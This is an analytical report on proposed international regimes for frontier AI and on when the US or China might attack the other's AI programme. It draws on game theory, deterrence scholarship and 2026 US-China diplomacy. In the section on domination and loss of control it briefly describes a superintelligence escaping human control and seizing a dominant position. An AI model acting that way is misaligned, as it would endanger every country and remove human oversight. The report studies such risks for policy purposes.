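# International regimes for frontier AI and the risk of pre-emptive conflict

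## What the proposed regimes are and why they are linked to war

International regimes for frontier AI are arrangements under which states would monitor one another's most advanced AI projects, share certain information about them and apply common safety rules to them. Nearly all are still proposals. Supporters give several reasons for them, one of which is the risk of war. A government that expects a rival's AI to dominate it, or expects the rival to lose control of that AI, may decide to attack the rival's AI programme while an attack can still work. Anyone designing a regime therefore has to ask whether each measure would raise, lower or not affect the risk of such an attack.

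### Frontier AI, compute and superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, as opposed to programs that do one job, such as reading X-rays. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make such systems in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among those making them in China. Each new model comes from a training run, in which thousands of chips process huge amounts of text and other data, often for months, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well.

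Compute is the processing work needed to train or run a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). If a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, or about 8.6 million seconds, and each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run uses roughly 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP faces extra duties. The largest recent runs use far more. Work on this scale needs specialised chips, large buildings and a great deal of electricity. Many proposals therefore start with compute, because outsiders have some hope of counting chips and finding data centres.

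The AI that chips produce is harder to measure than the chips themselves. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI the way an analyst counts planes or missiles, and that current tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and no one disputes that such a system would matter to the balance of power.

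Experts disagree about how quickly this change might come. AI already helps engineers build AI, and better AI could help them more, so that each generation speeds up the next. Researchers call the extreme version of this loop an "intelligence explosion". Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. The speed matters for the risk of war because it determines how long a rival has to react. Other states can adapt if the change takes decades, but if it takes months, a government that waits for proof may act too late.

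Since 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence", or "SI", to mean AI in general, because President Trump prefers the term, so an "SI incident" in a US document could involve an ordinary chatbot. Below, "superintelligence" as one word has its technical sense, and "SI" appears only where officials use it.

### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian forces had massed in Sinai and Israeli leaders said they expected war within days. Historians still argue about whether Egypt would have attacked. A state makes a preventive attack to stop a later shift of power. For example, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, from getting them.

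Writing on AI often mixes up pre-emptive and preventive attacks. Most of the attacks it calls "pre-emptive" are much closer to Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was preventive. In the usual scenario, a state sabotages or bombs data centres because of what a model might let its owner do in a year or two.

The distinction between pre-emptive and preventive motives affects what a regime can achieve. A pre-emptive motive, the fear of an imminent strike, grows out of alarm and misreading, so a phone line or an agreed procedure may reduce it. A preventive motive can persist even with perfect communication, because the weaker state may correctly foresee an outcome it dislikes. AI could strengthen both motives at once. Rendall and colleagues warn that a rapid advance could create a preventive motive by raising fears of a shifting balance of power, and that worries about a disarming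 first strike could create a pre-emptive one by making states "quick on the trigger in a crisis". The next section gives the formal condition under which attacking beats waiting.

### Domination and loss of control

Two fears could lead a government to attack. The first is that a rival will build very advanced AI, keep control of it and use it to dominate everyone else. This would require what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let a state impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Rendall and colleagues collect several ways that other analysts have suggested AI could provide one. AI might locate an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible an impenetrable missile defence. Either would cancel the nuclear deterrent that now protects the weaker side. AI might also help an attacker invent new biological weapons.

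The political scientist James Fearon objects that these methods could fail against countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts expect spies to steal any breakthrough before its owner gains much from it. Rendall and colleagues accept that the worries may be unjustified but reply that states might act on them anyway. That seems right, since governments act on what they believe. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Planners in Beijing could find this alarming even without a theory of superintelligence.

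The other fear is that a rival will lose control of the AI it builds, causing harm that nobody intended. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race pushes developers to cut back on safety work, and that a superintelligence that escaped human control could take the dominant position its makers had wanted. This would endanger every country, including those that took no part in the race and the one that "won" it. Rivals therefore share an interest in preventing loss of control, whereas they have no such common interest when the fear is domination by one state.

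These fears call for different remedies, and a measure that eases one can make the other worse. If a state convinces others that it can direct, correct and stop its most powerful system, they can worry less about an escape. But they may worry more about domination, because a superintelligence that reliably obeys one government would let that government dominate the rest.

Uncertainty makes both fears worse. Two governments that cannot measure AI capabilities may disagree about who is ahead, and each may enter a war expecting to win. A hidden cyberattack could add to this error, because the victim would enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were compromised. These arguments rest on past arms races and general theories of war. There is no publicly known case of a state attacking a rival's AI programme out of either fear, so nobody can estimate the size of the risk from past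 cases.

### Monitoring, disclosure and control

The proposals use various combinations of three instruments. Monitoring is the ongoing collection of information about AI development. It is meant to let states see a dangerous project early, so that they do not have to assume one exists. Transparency obligations are duties to disclose specified facts to other states or to an international body, so that rivals can check those facts instead of assuming the worst. Controllability standards are agreed tests that a system must pass, or safeguards it must have, before its developer trains it further or deploys it. They aim to make it less likely that anyone's AI escapes control.

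Controllability is the ability of those responsible for a system to direct, correct and stop it. Verification is narrower than monitoring. Photographing data centres by satellite every week is monitoring, while using the photographs to decide whether a state has kept a promise about a particular site is verification. A regime can include a lot of monitoring and hardly any verification.

None of these instruments is safe by default. A worried state can use a register of data centres to decide what to monitor, but an attacker can also use it to choose targets. An honest disclosure may reassure a rival that had imagined something worse, or show the rival that it is further behind than it thought. AI itself might help states monitor arms control agreements and perhaps bind themselves to promises they cannot now make credible. Proposals for implementing these instruments range from a two-country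 treaty to a world agency, and a later section compares them.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments have so far built much less. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries held talks on AI shortly before a September summit. Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. The US list is the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the full Chinese list appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the US passage on AI beside the one from China's State Council. The two passages closely match, with a few differences.

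| Point | US text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Stated purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |

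*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is odd but minor in itself. However, it shows that within a day the two governments published different accounts of what they had agreed, on a point where neither had anything to lose.

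More seriously, neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel and what notice each side would have to give the other. The Americans had earlier proposed something fairly specific, an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). In remarks that the US Treasury released on 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the channel would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving each country's models. He gave no start date or procedure, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

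Once such a channel works, it could carry a quick and credible message that a cyber intrusion was an accident. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power company in the other, that message might stop the victim from treating the intrusion as the start of an attack. The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which would help in the same way. Neither step would address the preventive motive for war, because better crisis communication would not reassure a state that fears how capable its rival will be in two years.

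Bessent's November remarks also included a plan for the two governments to share best practices for evaluating advanced models and testing them before release. This is relevant to the fear of losing control of AI, because better tests give developers a better chance of catching a dangerous model in time. But sharing a testing method doesn't show whether a government's own companies use it or what they have found with it.

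Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails". Bessent was more specific, describing an agreement that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. That account does not mention guardrails or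 a rule on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding covers only the use of AI in war. That use is a real problem. Rendall and colleagues worry that automation will shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and that a weaker nuclear power might hand launch decisions to a machine, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. But a state could follow the rule, keep a human in charge of every strike, and still race to build a superintelligence. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Those controls may persuade Beijing that the gap will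 grow, which would strengthen its motive for a preventive attack.

The two governments also want different things from the talks. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called in October for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* describes the same split in Shenzhen, where Trump opposed global rules and Xi urged coordination on safety. Wang mentioned no limit and no means of checking one, so this split does not mean that China is offering inspections that America refuses.

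The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who review the evidence on AI's risks and benefits and report every year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments and other interested parties, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI, and the United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. The panel has no power to enter laboratories or demand documents, but it could still help reduce the risk of war, because governments that accept the same estimate of what AI can do are less likely to develop exaggerated fears about it.

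The United States and China have not agreed to any binding limit on the development of frontier AI, or to any inspection of it. Only one of the eight September outcomes concerns AI, and it provides for talks and a channel. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is binding, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, excludes national defence and does not limit what anyone may build. Trump and Xi are due to meet once more this year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

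## Estimating when a state would attack a rival's AI programme

Before designing an agreement, it helps to estimate how tempted the United States and China would be to attack each other's AI programmes without one. No such attack has happened, so analysts start from theories of why states fight.

### Why war needs explaining

War is expensive, and both sides know this before it starts. If they could agree on roughly the outcome that fighting would produce, they could keep what it would have destroyed. Why states fight anyway is the central puzzle in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which illustrates it with two players who must divide $100. They can agree on a split or go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50 percent chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player (0.5 × 100 − 20), and both do better with any split that leaves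 each of them more than $30.

A deal to avoid war should exist even when a state expects to win or its rival is growing stronger, so neither condition is enough to explain a war. A theory of war also has to explain why the two sides fail to reach that deal or keep it.

Hidden information is one reason states fight instead of settling. If two players dividing $100 both feel certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division satisfies them both. They could share what they know, but each gains by looking stronger than it is, and real proof may reveal its plan. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan knew that its army was better than Russia thought, but explaining how it meant to win would have helped Russia to stop it. AI creates the same difficulty, since a government can hardly demonstrate its best cyberweapon without showing its rival which vulnerabilities to patch.

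The other main reason is the commitment problem, which arises because a state that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise today not to use that strength. This can cause war even when the two sides agree on every fact. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival has grown, and that it need not expect an invasion. By this logic, a government might bomb a rival's data centres even if it believed the rival would never attack.

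Better information does not solve a commitment problem and can make it worse. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which became more willing to fight as it learned that no concession it could accept would satisfy Hitler. Disclosure can therefore prevent a war that would have started from bluff or misreading, but it can also bring an attack forward if it confirms that a large shift of power is coming.

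### When attacking beats waiting

A simple model shows how large the shift in power has to be. Two states contest something worth 1 a year. The declining state would win a war with probability p1 this year and with a lower probability, p2, from next year on. The winner takes everything permanently, and the war costs the declining state c. That state values income next year at d times the same income this year, so 1 a year forever is worth 1/(1 − d), or 10 if d is 0.9.

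Attacking now is worth p1/(1 − d) − c.

To work out the value of waiting, suppose the rising state is as generous as it can be and hands over everything this year, which is worth 1. It cannot credibly promise to be generous later. From next year it will offer just enough to make the declining state indifferent to fighting, which is p2/(1 − d) − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + d[p2/(1 − d) − c]. Comparing the two values and rearranging gives the condition for an attack:

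p1 − d·p2 > (1 − d)(1 + (1 − d)c)

This is Fearon's condition, written using the declining state's chances of winning instead of the rising state's. It holds only if war has a positive value for the declining state both now and later. If a later war would have a negative value, the declining state cannot credibly threaten to fight one, so the rising state does not need to offer it anything.

With d = 0.9 and p1 = 0.5, the results are as follows.

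| Chance of winning later (p2) | Cost of war (c) | Value of attacking now | Best value of waiting | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.9 | Yes |
| 0.45 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.25 | No |
| 0.30 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |

When war costs 2, the state attacks if it expects its chances of winning to fall to 0.3, but waits if it expects them to fall only to 0.45. If war costs 4.5, the state waits even at 0.3. A later war would then have negative value, so the state expects no share of the stake after the first year, but it still prefers one year of full concessions to a war worth 0.5. The rising state must concede at least half of the stake in that first year to prevent an attack. The cost must exceed 5 before the weaker state will accept any terms it is offered. Nuclear retaliation restrains a weaker state in the same way, by making war so costly that even a peace on poor terms is better.

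The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose war costs 2 and the chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.3 in four yearly steps of 0.05. In the first year the left side of the condition is 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.095, which is below the 0.12 on the right, and it falls further in later years. The state never attacks, although it ends up as weak as in the top row of the table. The rising state can prevent war each year by making a concession, starting with about three-quarters of the stake.

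Powell shows that this holds generally. States fight when power shifts by more in one period than peace would save. If both states are very patient and war would destroy a fraction D of everything at stake, one state's chance of winning has to fall by more than D/(1 − D). That threshold is 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the stake, and 100 points if it would destroy half, so in the second case no fall could be large enough. The same threshold applies to pre-emptive attacks, where the shift is the gap between a state's chances of winning if it strikes first and if its enemy does.

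An agreement that slows the leading AI programme could therefore prevent an attack even if it left the final balance of power unchanged, provided that rivals believed the slower pace would last. Fearon mentions another way to prevent an attack, in which the rising state gives away part of what is making it stronger. For AI, that might mean sharing chips or models.

Leaders do not know p2, and few wars have a single cause. Fearon doubts that the preventive motive alone produced the First World War. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, and he thinks this fear made them more willing to risk a war that other causes helped to bring about.

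### A rule of thumb for attacks on AI

The model treats every attack as an all-out war, but an attack on an AI programme could be as small as a piece of malware in one data centre. A cruder rule fits this range better. Attack pays only if

q × s × L > K

Here q is the chance, as the attacker sees it, that the rival will gain a decisive advantage and use it, s is the chance that a strike would prevent this, L is the loss the attacker would avoid, and K is the loss it would suffer by attacking, including from retaliation. The rule is a simplification made for this report, and neither Fearon nor Powell proposes it.

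Suppose, using invented numbers, that the loss from being dominated is 100 and the loss from a nuclear war is 500. Bombing the rival's data centres carries a 10 percent chance of nuclear war, so K is 50, and has a 60 percent chance of working. Bombing is worthwhile only if q is above 0.83. Covert sabotage carries a 1 percent chance of nuclear war, so K is 5, but works only 20 percent of the time. It is worthwhile if q is above 0.25. In this example, a state is more likely to choose sabotage, even though it usually fails. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, which a later section examines.

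The rule sets a minimum, and a government that meets it may still have better options, such as defending itself, stealing the technology or negotiating. It may also prefer to wait if a strike will work as well next year as it does today, since it loses little by waiting and gains time to learn whether the danger is real. The pressure to strike grows when s is about to fall, for instance because the rival is moving its chips underground.

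In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of expert papers, Karl Mueller lists three ways to avert a preventive strike, which act on different parts of the rule. Hardening or hiding AI facilities lowers s. Threatening retaliation raises K. Reassurance and rewards, such as sharing technology, make not attacking more attractive and so reduce q or L. Mueller also warns that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations can stay hidden. A victim that cannot tell who attacked it cannot retaliate, so K stays low for the attacks that are most tempting.

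### How likely analysts think an attack is

The most direct study of this question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), published by RAND, a US research organisation. Burdette and Demelash ask what the political consequences would be if technologists are right that AGI will radically alter the global balance of power. RAND's later version is titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

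The study rests on four variables, which the newsletter Import AI lists: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well various preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is. In the rule of thumb, a strategy's effectiveness corresponds to s and its cost to K, while the expected shift and the expectation of conflict feed into q and L. The study finds that an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be quick and the first state's lead to last.

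The study applies these variables to three scenarios for preventive action and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The second finding may be surprising, because most of the worry about preventive war concerns a desperate state that has fallen behind.

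The rule of thumb suggests why the finding could be right. A laggard has to act on a forecast. It may doubt that AGI will be decisive or that the rival is close, and it would be attacking the more advanced side. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, so it has better grounds for estimating q as high. It may also have better tools for sabotage, which raises s, and may expect to weaken retaliation, which lowers K. But a monopolist could choose to stay ahead instead, which is less damaging to it than war.

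If the finding holds, a regime that reassures only the weaker side addresses only half of the problem. When a follower honestly reports that it will match the leader in six months, the leader also learns how long it has left to act. The follower may therefore need protection before it agrees to report anything.

Import AI sees a different dilemma in the study. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become seems like an obvious duty, but leaders who believe it are the most likely to attack.

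Other forecasters expect an attack under plausible conditions. One group of modellers assumes that access to AI capabilities will matter more than nearly anything else in world politics, and that the best AI will also make the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage keeps growing. Without international coordination, they think a state-backed race between superpowers would end in war, a permanent loss of human control, or one state's dominance over all the others. They expect war if AI research proves highly predictable or highly visible to opponents, because the laggard would at some point see that it will lose everything unless it acts, and would then be likely to launch a violent strike on the leader's programme. They are much less sure what happens if progress stalls before AI can automate its own development.

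*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's theory to reach a similar conclusion. It finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, and attributes this risk more to commitment problems than to hidden information.

These forecasts conflict with the RAND study less than they seem to. The modellers assume that AI is decisive and that leaders know it, whereas the study treats both as variables. If both assumptions hold, q and L are close to their maximum, and even a strike that does the attacker serious harm may be worthwhile. RAND's low probability reflects doubt that leaders will be so sure and that a strike would both work and have consequences the attacker could bear. Both conclusions depend on judgements about how leaders would think.

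The modellers and Sarah Kreps do differ over visibility. In the models, a visible programme triggers the strike. Kreps argues nearly the opposite in her and her colleagues' collection. She expects the main danger to come from a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states can easily misjudge one another, and thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Both could be right about different cases, because an honest disclosure can lower or raise a rival's estimate of q. The designer of a disclosure rule therefore needs some idea of what the disclosures would reveal.

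According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a paper on the geopolitical risks of a race to AGI, uncertainty about what AGI will do might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong. The same uncertainty might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

Rendall and colleagues are inclined to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme at present. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a programme, and bombing would mean attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China doing that. But they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, if the alternative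 was a rival with a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion. The fast, visible progress that worries the modellers might therefore change sceptical leaders' minds, but it would also leave them little time to consider anything except force.

### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

The estimate depends heavily on whether nuclear weapons will still protect a state whose rival has far better AI. If they will, domination is harder to achieve and L is smaller. If they won't, a nuclear-armed state that is behind in AI has a reason to act while its weapons are still effective.

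In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a state would need one of two things to escape the threat of nuclear retaliation: a first strike that destroyed all of the enemy's nuclear weapons, or a nearly perfect defence against those that survived.

In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time. This would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Even if each of 1,000 independent steps worked 99.9 percent of the time, the chance that all worked would be only about 37 percent. The defender could also use decoys to make the task harder. An attacker might instead use AI to disable the enemy's command systems, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, and states can cut those systems off from outside networks more thoroughly than they do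 now.

A missile shield has similar weaknesses. Fearon notes that missiles can change course unpredictably and that a state can deliver nuclear bombs without missiles, for example by smuggling them into the enemy's cities in advance. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

Fearon also does not think that an AI-driven economic boom would let a state conquer a nuclear rival. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.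 He therefore concludes that fear of a rival reaching AGI first does not justify a pre-emptive attack. He worries more about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons and about mass propaganda.

His argument has limits, some of which he acknowledges. It would fail if AI could control the minds of a country's leaders. Smaller improvements in first-strike capability could still set off an arms race or make both sides nervous in a crisis, and short timelines could lead to panic. The protection also covers only states that have nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally willing to defend them. A data centre in any other country would be much less risky to attack.

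Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They cite the suggestion that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason not to be certain, but it is of very little use to a defence planner. Fearon answers that anyone who assumes AI can do anything physics permits can imagine endless threats with no defence against them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all such research everywhere at once, including one's own.

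On the evidence available, Fearon's technical argument is the stronger one, at least for systems that people can describe. But as Mueller points out, fear of a disarming strike could still lead a state to attack, even if such a strike is technically unrealistic. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, likewise warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent. Measures that keep nuclear forces visibly secure, such as quieter submarines and command systems kept off the network, would reduce that fear. A state can take these measures without anyone's consent, and they may prevent more attacks than some agreements about AI would.

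### Taiwan

Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would worsen this dispute and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

The rule of thumb partly explains why a blockade of Taiwan might attract a worried Chinese government. A blockade would cut the supply of chips to American AI companies without a strike on American soil, so it might look less likely to bring nuclear retaliation than bombing data centres in the United States. American export controls add to the attraction, because a country that cannot buy the best chips loses less if production stops. However, installed chips would keep running, so a blockade might slow a project that needed several more years of new hardware but would do little against a model that was months from completion. It could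 also bring the United States into a war over the island, which would undo much of the reduction in K.

Fearon considers whether AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. He thinks the United States and its partners could make their missiles much harder to hit with the methods that protect nuclear forces. He also lists Taiwan among the issues that nuclear powers may care about enough to knowingly raise the risk of nuclear war.

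A war over Taiwan could start for reasons unrelated to AI and still spread to AI programmes. Once the United States and China were fighting, many of the consequences that had deterred each from attacking would already have happened, so each would have less to lose by striking the other's data centres. An AI treaty could not prevent this by itself. Its designers would have to rely on diplomacy to keep the peace over Taiwan, or try to get both sides to spare AI facilities even in wartime.

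## Working out whether states would race or hold back

A government that fears a rival's AI can attack, race to build its own first, or slow down and hope the rival does the same. An agreement to slow down will last only if each side prefers keeping it to breaking it. Analysts mostly use game theory to work out when that is so. They treat each state as a player that picks the move with the best expected result for itself, given what it thinks the other will do.

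Two games dominate this debate. In the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. In a coordination game, each player wants to match the other's choice. In the version relevant here, both states prefer joint restraint, but neither wants to be the only one holding back.

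A pair of moves is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither player can gain by changing only its own move. The prisoner's dilemma has one such pair, mutual betrayal, while the coordination game has two, one better for both players than the other. A treaty is therefore harder to make work in a prisoner's dilemma, because it must change what each side gains from cheating. In a coordination game, it only has to give each side confidence that the other will comply.

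### A single choice between caution and haste

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that an AI race could be either game. In its model, two countries choose at the same time between a cautious path to AGI and a hasty one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets there first gains A, and the other gains a smaller amount, B, from using the technology later. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one is cautious, it comes first with probability x, which is below 0.5. Haste by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which represents shared dangers such as losing control of the system.

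| | Country 2 cautious | Country 2 hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 cautious** | Each gets 0.5A + 0.5B | Country 1: xA + (1 − x)B − c; Country 2: (1 − x)A + xB − c |
| **Country 1 hasty** | Country 1: (1 − x)A + xB − c; Country 2: xA + (1 − x)B − c | Each gets 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose the rival is cautious. Switching to haste raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it brings the cost c. If the rival is already hasty, the switch is worth the same amount and adds no cost, because both countries will bear c anyway. Haste is therefore always the best reply to haste. It is also the best reply to caution if

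(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The two tables below give the payoffs for a cost below 16 and a cost above it, with Country 1's payoff first.

| c = 10 | Country 2 cautious | Country 2 hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 cautious** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **Country 1 hasty** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

| c = 25 | Country 2 cautious | Country 2 hasty |
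|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 cautious** | 60, 60 | 19, 51 |
| **Country 1 hasty** | 51, 19 | 35, 35 |

When c is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better with haste whether its rival is cautious (66 rather than 60) or hasty (50 rather than 34), so both end up with 50, although mutual caution would have given each 60. When c is 25, a country facing a cautious rival does better by staying cautious (60 rather than 51), so mutual caution is stable. Mutual haste is also stable, because a country facing a hasty rival still does better with haste (35 rather than 19).

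In the second table, a country does better by being cautious if it thinks its rival will be cautious with a probability r greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. This threshold is 16/25, or 64 percent. If c were 100, it would be 16 percent.

A regime could also reduce the advantage of winning. If the agreement gave the loser enough of the benefits to raise B from 20 to 60, the gain from haste would fall to 8, and even a cost of 10 would make mutual caution stable. States would also see less to gain from haste if they believed the advantage was smaller. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would shrink the gap between A and B.

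Abraham and colleagues assume that one hasty country is as dangerous as two, so a country that holds back alone makes nobody safer. This assumption matters a great deal, and they list it among the things that later work could change. If c were instead 10 when one country hurries and 30 when both do, a country would do better to be cautious against a hasty rival (34 versus 30), but would still do better to hurry against a cautious one (66 versus 60). This is the game of chicken, in which each side gains by convincing the other that it will never slow down. It may be worse than the prisoner's dilemma for anyone trying to prevent a war, because it rewards reckless public commitments.

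### Repeated choices

Governments can change course many times before AGI arrives, so Abraham and colleagues model their choices as a repeated game. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so in the model it arrives in each round with probability 1 − p. If the two countries knew which round would be the last, both would cheat in it, since neither could be punished afterwards, and by the same reasoning they would cheat in every earlier round. Until AGI arrives, both countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress.

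First suppose that each country picks one policy and sticks to it. Let G be the interim return per round to each country when both are cautious, and H the return to a country that hurries alone. Mutual caution is stable if

[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < G − H

With c = 10 and a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, caution has to earn at least 0.67 more per round than hurrying unilaterally. That may be hard, since a developer that releases products sooner usually earns money sooner. With c = 25, caution holds as long as hurrying unilaterally earns less than 1 extra per round. A distant AGI therefore doesn't favour caution by itself, because it gives more weight to the interim returns, which may favour either policy.

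Repetition helps more when countries can respond to each other. Under what game theorists call a "grim trigger", both stay cautious until one hurries, and then both hurry for good. If interim returns are equal, hurrying gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) only if AGI arrives before the rival reacts, and it guarantees that AGI will come at cost c whenever it does arrive. Caution holds if

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

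The single choice was a prisoner's dilemma when c = 10, but caution now holds if the chance of AGI arriving before the rival reacts is below 62.5 percent.

A round in this game is the time a rival needs to notice cheating, so the outcome depends on the speed of monitoring. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any month. If a rival detects cheating within a month, the cheater's expected gain is 1.6, far below the loss of 10. If detection takes a year, the chance of AGI arriving first is 72 percent and the expected gain rises to 11.5, which is enough to break the agreement. An agreement may therefore hold for years and then fail as AGI gets closer, unless detection becomes faster.

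Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful about repeated play. In Root's basic game, the United States and China would get the highest economic growth by cooperating, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI breakthroughs might make possible, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the competition fiercer and the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of the technology. These dangers could give both countries a reason to support non-proliferation.

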